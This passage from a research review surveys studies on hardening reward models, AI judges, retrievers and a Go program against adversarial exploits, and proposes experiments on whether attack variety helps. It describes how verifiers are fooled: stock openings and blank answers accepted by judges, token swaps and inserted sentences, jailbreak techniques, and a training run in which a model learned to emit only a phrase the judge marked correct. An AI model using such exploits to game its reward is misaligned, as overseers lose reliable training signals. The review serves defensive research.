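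Pathmanathan and Huang searched for variants of only 5 per cent of their training pairs, about 2,100 in one dataset and 3,750 in the other. They added the variants that fooled the reward model to the original data and retrained. They then tested the new model on answers that a different language model had altered by padding them, or by capitalising, repeating or misspelling harmful words. The search had produced none of these alterations, so they were a better held-out test than repeating the original attack. In the 2026 version of their paper, they report that robustness improved by 35 to 45 per cent on average, with no loss of accuracy on unaltered answers.

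All four alterations change the surface of an answer, and none adapts to the hardened model. The paper compares hardening with ordinary training and with a method that adds answers to unrelated prompts, so the results show that targeted attacks helped but not whether using a variety of them did.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* used an even simpler source of attacks. The researchers found the problem when a training run collapsed and the model learned to write only a stock opening phrase. The judge, a 72-billion-parameter model that compared answers with a reference solution, marked the phrase as correct. To harden judges against this, the researchers cut 20,000 model-written solutions down to their first sentences, labelled them wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples.

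"Using Diverse Attackers to Harden AI Verifiers" tests the judges on ten triggers kept out of training, namely blank space, punctuation marks and stock openings in several languages. It has a good control, an earlier judge built from the same 7-billion-parameter model as the hardened judge and trained on the same 160,000 examples. On a set of open-ended questions, the earlier judge accepted a blank answer 11.5 per cent of the time and one of the stock openings 10.9 per cent of the time. The hardened judge accepted them 0.1 and 2.0 per cent of the time. Its agreement with human judges was still high (a Cohen's kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement), so it was not simply rejecting everything.

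Training on whole sentences protected the judge against blank space, even though the two look nothing alike, perhaps because both are answers with no content. A larger hardened judge, with 32 billion parameters, was less well protected and still accepted some punctuation marks about 5 per cent of the time on the same questions. The test did not cover empty phrases at the end of a solution, such as a claim to have checked the work, which the researchers leave to future studies. Removing the question from the judge's prompt also reduced the problem substantially, without any hardening.

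### Whether robustness carries over to another attack

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) directly studied transfer in reward models and two kinds of search model, retrievers and rerankers, which score how relevant a passage is to a query. All of these models fail in the same checkable way, by scoring a worse text above a better one.

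They hardened a separate copy of each model with each of five methods. The first trains the model on random edits to characters and words. HotFlip uses the model's gradients to choose which tokens to swap. PGD shifts the numbers that represent the tokens inside the model, and injection training inserts unrelated sentences. The last method teaches the model to score paraphrases alike, which *reWordBench* also tried. A combined version used all the methods except paraphrasing.

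The table shows the results for a reward model with 3 billion parameters. In the first three attacks, a search edits a rejected answer until it outscores the preferred one. Each cell gives the success rate followed by the average number of steps, with a failed attack counted as 512 steps. The last column shows how often an inserted sentence raised the score of a good answer.

| Hardened on | Character and word edits | HotFlip swaps | Swaps proposed by a language model | Inserted sentence |
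|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.3%, 98 | 95.3%, 94 | 99.3%, 49 | 2.33% |
| Character and word edits | 67.0%, 256 | 88.0%, 176 | 96.0%, 71 | 1.79% |
| HotFlip swaps | 73.7%, 226 | 68.3%, 258 | 97.0%, 76 | 2.04% |
| PGD | 89.0%, 148 | 92.7%, 123 | 98.0%, 66 | 1.99% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0%, 163 | 92.0%, 142 | 97.7%, 74 | 0.03% |
| Paraphrases | 92.7%, 128 | 94.0%, 118 | 98.7%, 61 | 2.23% |
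| Combination | 62.7%, 276 | 64.7%, 272 | 97.0%, 83 | 0.03% |

The combined model was at least as robust as any other to the attacks it had trained on. The fourth column matters more, since no model had trained on swaps proposed by a language model. That attack needed 83 steps to fool the combined model, compared with 76 for the best single method, but it still succeeded 97 per cent of the time. Its success rate was slightly lower against the model trained on character and word edits alone. So combining methods protected broadly against known attacks but helped only a little against an unfamiliar one.

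Transfer was worse for rerankers. Training on character and word edits raised the success rate of inserted sentences from 21.1 to 23.0 per cent. Training on inserted sentences cut it to 0.2 per cent but raised the success rate of HotFlip swaps from 97.9 to 100 per cent. HotFlip swaps succeeded 94.5 per cent of the time against the combined reranker, compared with 88.3 per cent against the one trained only on those swaps.

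Tamber and colleagues allowed each search up to 512 steps with 256 candidates per step. When they used a simpler search with about a sixteenth of that budget, hardening appeared to reduce the success rate of attacks on a retriever far more than it did under the larger search. Testing a hardened verifier with a small attack budget can therefore overestimate its robustness.

"Using Diverse Attackers to Harden AI Verifiers" also trains chatbots on the scores of the combined reward model. A model judge preferred these chatbots to ones trained on the unhardened reward model in about 46 per cent of comparisons, and preferred the latter in 39 to 43 per cent. The paper does not train a chatbot on any of the single-method reward models, so a single method may have been enough to produce the gain.

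### The studies side by side

The table puts these studies next to the OpenAI experiment.

| Study | Model hardened | Attacker, and any source of variety | Training mix | Test outside the training attacks | Result | Left untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues | Verifier of maths word problems | Sneaky prover, with a pool of earlier provers | Half correct, equal shares for earlier provers | Provers with other reward formulas | Attacks needed more training steps | Attackers of a different kind |
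| Juneja and colleagues | Step-level maths verifier | Trained generator, with an entropy bonus, a closeness penalty and past generators | Half correct steps, half generated errors | Solvers' own errors on unfamiliar problems | Solver accuracy rose by 3.4 points | A new attacker |
| Bukharin and colleagues | Chat reward model | Trained attacker, with no reward for variety | Original pairs plus about 1,000 attacks | None, only the same attack again | The attack stopped working after two rounds | Other attacks, or a more varied set of the same size |
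| Pathmanathan and Huang | Chat reward models | Guided writing, with searches for both kinds of error | Original pairs plus variants of at most 5 per cent of them | Four surface changes from another model | Robustness improved by 35 to 45 per cent | A less varied set of the same size |
| *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* | Judges with a reference answer | First sentences of 20,000 solutions | 160,000 ordinary examples plus the 20,000 | Ten unseen triggers | Most false acceptances fell to near zero | Empty phrases at the end of a solution |
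| Tamber and colleagues | Retrievers, rerankers and reward models | Edits, swaps and insertions, alone or combined | One altered copy of each text, plus PGD in the combination | Swaps proposed by a language model | More steps to succeed, but still 97 per cent success on the reward model | The combination without PGD |

None of these studies varied diversity while holding both attack strength and the amount of data fixed. They give good evidence that hardening helps, but weak evidence that variety is the reason. Some came fairly close. The judge study has a control with the same base model, but the hardened judge trained on 20,000 more examples. Tamber and colleagues gave each text one altered copy whether they used one method or several, so the number of altered texts stayed the same. However, their combination also added PGD, and the methods in it differ in strength. Of the experiments covered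 earlier, Shihab and Afrin's archive showed no clear benefit from variety, and PIPETTE's more varied attacks on agents were also more numerous.

### A controlled test

The missing experiment needs a verifier of maths solutions, a reliable answer key, and a large pool of wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. Trained provers, an archive search and rules that insert errors can all contribute to the pool. The patch test then sorts the pool into groups that exploit different weaknesses. Suppose this gives twelve groups. The experimenter keeps four out of training and uses the other eight to build the following arms, each with 4,000 wrong solutions and the same 4,000 correct ones.

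| Arm | Weaknesses in training | Wording | Wrong solutions per weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors | None, since the verifier already rejects them | Varied | – |
| One weakness, one style | 1 | Uniform | 4,000 |
| One weakness, many styles | 1 | Varied | 4,000 |
| Two weaknesses | 2 | Varied | 2,000 |
| Four weaknesses | 4 | Varied | 1,000 |
| Eight weaknesses | 8 | Varied | 500 |

Attack strength should also be matched across arms. If the verifier gives unit errors an average score of 0.9 and missing cases 0.6, an arm made only of unit errors contains stronger attacks than a mixed arm. The experimenter can sort the pool by the original verifier's score and draw the same number of attacks from each score band for every arm except the first. Strength should be matched only on the original verifier, because attacks on a single weakness will soon stop fooling the verifier during hardening,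 and that loss of strength is part of the effect of narrowness.

The experiment should run three times, each time holding out a different four of the twelve groups, so that every group is unseen once. The single weakness should also vary, because some weaknesses may improve the verifier more than others. Six arms, three rotations and three random seeds require 54 hardening runs, which is feasible for a small verifier.

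Before measuring anything, the experimenter adjusts each hardened verifier's threshold until it accepts the same share of fresh correct solutions, say 90 per cent. The main measurements are then:

- **Unseen groups.** How often the verifier accepts attacks from the four held-out groups, on average and for the worst group.
- **Trained groups.** How often it still accepts new attacks from the groups it trained on. With 500 examples of each, the eight-weakness arm might leave all of them half open.
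- **A new attacker.** How many steps a fresh sneaky prover needs to succeed, with an equal budget for every verifier, and which weaknesses it ends up using. One seed per arm and rotation would take 18 provers.
- **Natural errors.** How often the verifier accepts honest mistakes from solvers that played no part in training.

If acceptance of attacks from the unseen groups falls steadily as the number of training weaknesses rises from one to eight, weakness diversity helps. If the arm with one weakness in many styles does just as well, varying the wording was enough. If all the arms with successful attacks do equally well and beat the arm with ordinary errors, the benefit comes from training on attacks that succeed. If the verifier improves only on the trained groups, that would mean training fixes only the weaknesses it covers, and a developer has to find every weakness separately.

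The experimenter should count weaknesses, not individual attacks, when judging whether a difference is real, since thousands of test attacks on one weakness are still only one case. For example, if diversity made no difference, the eight-weakness arm would do better than the one-weakness arm on 10 or more of the 12 unseen groups about 2 per cent of the time, assuming the groups are independent. Groups held out together share the same verifiers, so the true figure would be somewhat higher.

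An easier first step would be to repeat Tamber and colleagues' comparison without PGD, since the models, data and attacks already exist. Each text would still get one altered copy. Some arms would use a single method throughout, and another would choose a method at random for each text, with attacks matched for strength. Swaps proposed by a language model would again be the unseen attack. This would mostly test variety of form.

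## Asking whether unseen exploits are new or recombined

Hardening a verifier on some weaknesses can help against others only if the two groups have something in common. There are two views of how often they do.

On the recombination view, new exploits mostly combine a limited set of elements, such as padding, false confidence or a skipped check. A verifier that can handle every element should therefore handle exploits nobody has written yet. On the open-ended view, attackers keep finding new kinds of exploit, so hardening on a wider set of attacks covers more exploits but leaves the verifier open to new kinds. Varied attackers are useful on either view, but the views differ on whether the work ever ends and on whether the next round should combine known elements or look for unknown ones.

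The recombination view is attractive because it would give a developer far less to cover. If there are 20 elements and an exploit uses up to three of them, there are 20 single-element exploits, 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. The developer would need to cover 20 elements instead of 1,350 exploits, provided that the verifier learns each element separately and still recognises it when others are present. This condition can fail. Tramèr and Boneh's image classifiers were less robust to mixtures of two attacks than to either attack used separately.

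### Splitting jailbreaks into elements

*Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2025) argues that unseen attacks recombine earlier techniques, based on a study of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chat model to answer requests it should refuse. The researchers collected attacks from 32 papers published over two years. They used a language model to identify the techniques, or "adversarial skills", in each attack. They then used dictionary learning to compress these skills into a smaller set of primitives, each with a readable description. The strategy dictionary for prompt injections by He et al. adapts a similar approach.

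The researchers then tested whether skills from earlier attacks could account for later ones. Combinations of a few earlier skills explained the unseen attacks well, and the explanations improved as the dictionary of skills grew. The researchers also hardened chat models on varied combinations of skills instead of whole attacks. These models resisted unseen jailbreaks much better, including multi-turn ones, and still seldom refused harmless requests. Covering more skills mattered, and adding more data alone was not enough.

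This is good evidence for chat models, but it may not apply to verifiers. Every jailbreak has a harmful request behind it, so a model can learn to ignore the trick and judge the request. Wrong solutions need not have anything in common except being wrong. A verifier that has learned to ignore confident wording still has to find the error, and finding a unit error takes a different skill from finding a missing case.

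### Explanations that fit too easily

Descriptions of attacks all describe ways of fooling a model, so their embeddings are similar and easy to rebuild from a dictionary of basic vectors. If every embedding has a cosine similarity of 0.7 with their average direction, a single basic vector in that direction accounts for 49 per cent of each embedding's squared length, even when the attack works in an entirely new way.

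He and colleagues noticed a related problem. When an injection uses a strategy missing from their dictionary, the mathematics can still give some weight to loosely related primitives. They therefore use a grader for their explainability score, but the grader's judgement depends on how general the primitives are. A primitive such as "the solution sounds more certain than it should" would cover almost any successful attack on a verifier, so it wouldn't help a developer decide what to train on.

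Still, the scores are informative, since PIPETTE-Red's dictionary scored far higher than RL-Hammer's on the same unseen attacks. If the method could explain any attack with any dictionary, both would have scored high.

The attack literature may also make recombination look more common than it is. Researchers read one another's papers, so they would reuse earlier ideas even if the space of possible attacks were enormous. And a language model's description of an old attack could already contain newer ideas, because the model may have been trained on text about later attacks.

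A fairer test would fix the dictionary before the later attacks existed and compare it with a control, such as a dictionary of the same size built from descriptions of ordinary email scams. If the control explained the later attacks almost as well, the high scores would be weak evidence that those attacks recombine earlier ones. Hardening is an even better test because a vague description can't make a model robust, so the training result in *Adversarial Déjà Vu* is more persuasive than its explanation scores.

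### Go programs that lose to the same trick in new shapes

The open-ended view draws on an older experiment with Go. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried to harden KataGo, an open-source program that plays far better than any human. Earlier researchers had trained an adversary that beat KataGo in 97 per cent of games, although the adversary loses to amateurs. In what they called a cyclic attack, KataGo ends up with a ring-shaped group of stones, misjudges how vulnerable the ring is, and loses it.

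Tseng and colleagues tested three defences by training adversaries against each defended program. The first was already in use: KataGo's developer had begun starting a small share of its practice games from hand-written positions that showed the attack. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which an adversary and the program trained in turns, and the program played 18 per cent of its games against the latest adversary. For the third, they trained a new program that used a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the original design caused the weakness. In the table, search is the number of positions the program examines before each move. KataGo is already superhuman at a search of 64.

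| Defence | What the new adversary did | Program's search | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, to December 2023 | A new kind of exploit, the "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-written positions, to December 2023 | Cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-written positions, to May 2024 | Cyclic attack with a bigger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, last adversary in the series | Cyclic attack with a small group inside the ring | 65,536 | 42% |
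| Nine rounds, separately trained adversary | Cyclic attack with a long ring | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic attack on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did work against the attacks they had trained on. Given a moderate amount of search, the program from each of the nine rounds usually beat the adversary it had trained against and all the earlier ones. But new adversaries took much less computing power to train than the defended program. The separately trained one used less than 5 per cent as much.

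The results don't fit the open-ended view very well. The gift attack was a new kind of exploit, in which the program needlessly gives up two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. Almost all the others were versions of the cyclic attack that differed in the size and location of the ring and in the stones inside it. Human players find these differences subtle and can defend against every version about equally easily.

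The results don't fit the recombination view either. The stock of exploits looks small, but covering it didn't protect the program, because learning to handle one ring taught it little about the next. Tseng and colleagues concluded that what the program learned does not generalise smoothly between versions. A verifier with the same trouble might learn to reject hours added to minutes and still accept kilograms added to grams. By the patch test, these would be two weaknesses, though a person would see one. Counting them separately is right for choosing training data, even if it doesn't help explain the verifier.

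The adversaries' starting points may also have influenced which exploits they found. Most adversaries began as copies of the original cyclic adversary, but Tseng and colleagues describe two that began from an earlier version, saved before it had learned the cyclic attack. One found the gift attack, and the other still found the cyclic attack. Two runs are too few to estimate how many kinds of exploit are left, but they suggest that restarting attackers from versions saved before they learned a known attack is worth the compute.

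### How far Go resembles verification

Tseng and colleagues chose Go because it should be easy to defend. The program is superhuman, attackers have a limited number of legal moves, and making the program more robust need not make it play worse. A verifier has none of these advantages, so by this argument it should be harder to protect.

Hardening a verifier might be easier than hardening KataGo in some respects. A verifier learns from labelled work by many different writers, whereas KataGo learned mostly by playing against itself, which Tseng and colleagues suspect left it with a blind spot. Their adversaries could also query KataGo's network while planning each move, but a sneaky prover usually gets only a score for a finished solution.

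The most important difference between Go programs and verifiers may be how much computing power it takes to find attacks. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing power as training the defence, which limited how many attacks the program could train against. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program completely, and they call for more efficient ways to find them. A verifier judges a solution in one step, with no game to play out, so a developer can collect many more attacks.

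### A classifier attacked by people, paraphrases and a rewriting tool

An earlier experiment at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is closer to verification. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) hardened a classifier that read three sentences of a story and a proposed fourth, and judged whether any character was injured in the fourth. Like a verifier, the classifier gave one verdict on each text, and the dangerous mistake was to accept a bad text.

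They attacked it in three ways, adding the successful attacks to its training data each time:

- Contractors wrote injurious sentences that the classifier rated as safe. This gave 1,492 training examples.
- GPT-3 paraphrased those sentences, and the team kept only paraphrases that the classifier still accepted. This gave 12,514 examples.
- Contractors rewrote sentences with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the score. This gave 4,904 examples.

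Ziegler and colleagues kept the training set at 166,210 examples by removing one ordinary example for every attack they added, so a larger training set can't explain any gain. This design doesn't separate the effect of attack variety from that of attack number, since both grew together.

Hardening doubled the time contractors needed to find a new attack with the tool, from 13 to 26 minutes, and raised it from 20 to 44 minutes without the tool. Each added set of attacks also made the rewriting tool less effective, so the attack methods overlapped to some extent, as would be expected if unseen exploits are recombinations of known ones.

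The sentences that fooled the final classifier fooled the earlier ones almost as often, so Ziegler and colleagues infer that most of the remaining failures had been there from the start. If so, these attacks were new to the researchers but exploited old weaknesses that three attack methods had failed to close. Members of the research team also found more blatant injuries than the contractors had, partly because they searched differently. Contractors typically succeeded with borderline cases, such as a sentence implying that a character's father had died at some point in the past.

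The doubling may overstate the improvement. The team later suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise telltale signs of the contractors' attacks. Many contractors had also reused a few simple tactics, and the team had updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted rewrites. The team thought more frequent updates might have forced the contractors to try other tactics.

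The experiment is a limited guide for two other reasons. People can often disagree about whether a sentence implies an injury, while a maths answer is right or wrong. The hardened classifier also rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, which barely mattered in Redwood's set-up because the story generator could try again. A verifier that supplies rewards would, if equally strict, deny them to about a quarter of correct work.

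Later experiments with language models also fall between the two views. Bullwinkel and colleagues' chat model and Tamber and colleagues' reward model both gained some protection against unfamiliar attacks but remained vulnerable to them.

### Errors that the verifier can't recognise

A verifier can't always learn to catch an error by seeing more examples of it, though both views assume it can. For example, a verifier that can't multiply three-digit numbers by two-digit ones may find a solution with 347 × 86 = 29,842, which is right, and one with 347 × 86 = 29,742 equally plausible. Hardening on thousands of wrong products can teach it to memorise those products or to distrust long multiplication in general, but not to tell the two solutions apart.

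Gupta and Joshi's margin, 1 − a − b, is zero when the verifier can't distinguish right products from wrong ones, because it then accepts both at the same rate, so a = 1 − b. Changing the threshold changes a and b together and leaves the margin at zero. More varied attacks of the same sort don't help either.

Redwood's classifier seems to have had this problem. It was a small model, with 304 million parameters, and Ziegler and colleagues thought its limited ability probably explained many of its failures. The team later found that it had not fitted its adversarial training examples. At a threshold of 0.5, it rated more than 99 per cent of the held-back tool-assisted rewrites as safe, although about two-thirds of them described injuries. A developer who saw only the remaining failures might have concluded that there would always be new exploits, when the classifier was failing on a kind of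 attack it had already trained on.

Larger models seem to gain more from hardening. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024) reports that robustness rose clearly with size among language models hardened on attacks, but rose little among those trained only on ordinary data. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), larger hardened models were also more robust to attacks somewhat different from the one used in training, but their robustness did not carry over, at any size, to an attack placed at the beginning of the input.

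Larger models gained less than small ones from hardening when the training attack was just a string of random tokens. On small models, this training cut the success of GCG, a much stronger attack that uses the model's gradients, from over 95 per cent to under 75 per cent. The larger models may have gained less because they already resisted random strings. A capable verifier may therefore need to be trained against strong attacks as well as varied ones.

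General ability isn't enough. KataGo plays Go at a superhuman level, but even with many examples it never properly learned to judge a ring of stones, a skill amateurs pick up easily. Ziegler and colleagues likewise expected a larger classifier to do much better but still have the same kind of problem, because even the best models of the time failed to understand many things that people understand.

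To find out whether a weakness is beyond the verifier's ability, a developer can train a copy on a few thousand matched pairs, each containing a correct solution and the same solution with one error inserted. If the copy can't tell which solution is correct in new pairs of the same type, more attacks are unlikely to help. A larger verifier might help, or the developer could give the verifier a calculator or time to reason before its verdict. In Go, extra search helped against the separately trained adversary, which won 81 per cent of games when the program examined 512 positions per move but 4 per cent when it examined 4,096.

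The same check could show whether Juneja and colleagues' verifier overlooked misapplied theorems because it had trained on few such errors, as they suspected, or because it lacked the mathematical ability to spot them.

### What would favour each view

The rate at which new kinds of exploit turn up is evidence of whether the stock of exploits is limited. Suppose a developer labels successful attacks by exploit and finds 12 kinds in the first 100 attacks, 15 in the first 200, and 16 in both the first 400 and the first 800. This would suggest a limited stock. Counts of 12, 19, 30 and 48 would instead suggest that new kinds will keep appearing.

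A simple estimate, known as Good–Turing, gives the chance that the next successful attack will be of an unseen kind:

chance of a new kind ≈ f₁ / n

where n is the number of attacks so far and f₁ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once. With 500 attacks and two such kinds, the chance is 0.4 per cent. With 40, it is 8 per cent. The estimate covers only further attacks from the same source. A collapsed attacker would produce a very low figure, so the developer should calculate it for several attackers that started from different models, and then check whether each one's exploits appear in the others' lists.

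Counting has to go on for a long time to be useful. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) describes a practical way to do this. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, which resembles checking a step in a solution. Because years of data collection would have been impractical, the researchers ran many small rounds on a small set of passages. A verifier team could do the same with 50 maths problems and 20 rounds of attack and hardening. The result would apply only to those problems, but it would show whether the exploits run out.

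The most direct test would be to harden a verifier on combinations of every known exploit element, train a new attacker against it, and examine how that attacker succeeds.

| What the new attacker's successes look like | What this favours | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| There are almost none, even with a large budget | Recombination | Confirm with an attacker from another model family |
| Known elements in unfamiliar combinations | A limited stock, but the verifier hasn't learned the elements separately | Train on more combinations |
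| Small variations on one exploit from training | Neither view; this is the pattern in Go | Run the ability check, then generate variations by rule |
| Elements missing from the list | The open-ended view | Keep searching, and expect to patch after release |

Someone who did not compile the list of elements should sort the exploits, using written definitions fixed in advance. Otherwise, a loose definition can make any new exploit count as recombined, and a strict one can make any recombined exploit count as new. Having two people independently sort a few dozen attacks would show how much the answer depends on the sorter.
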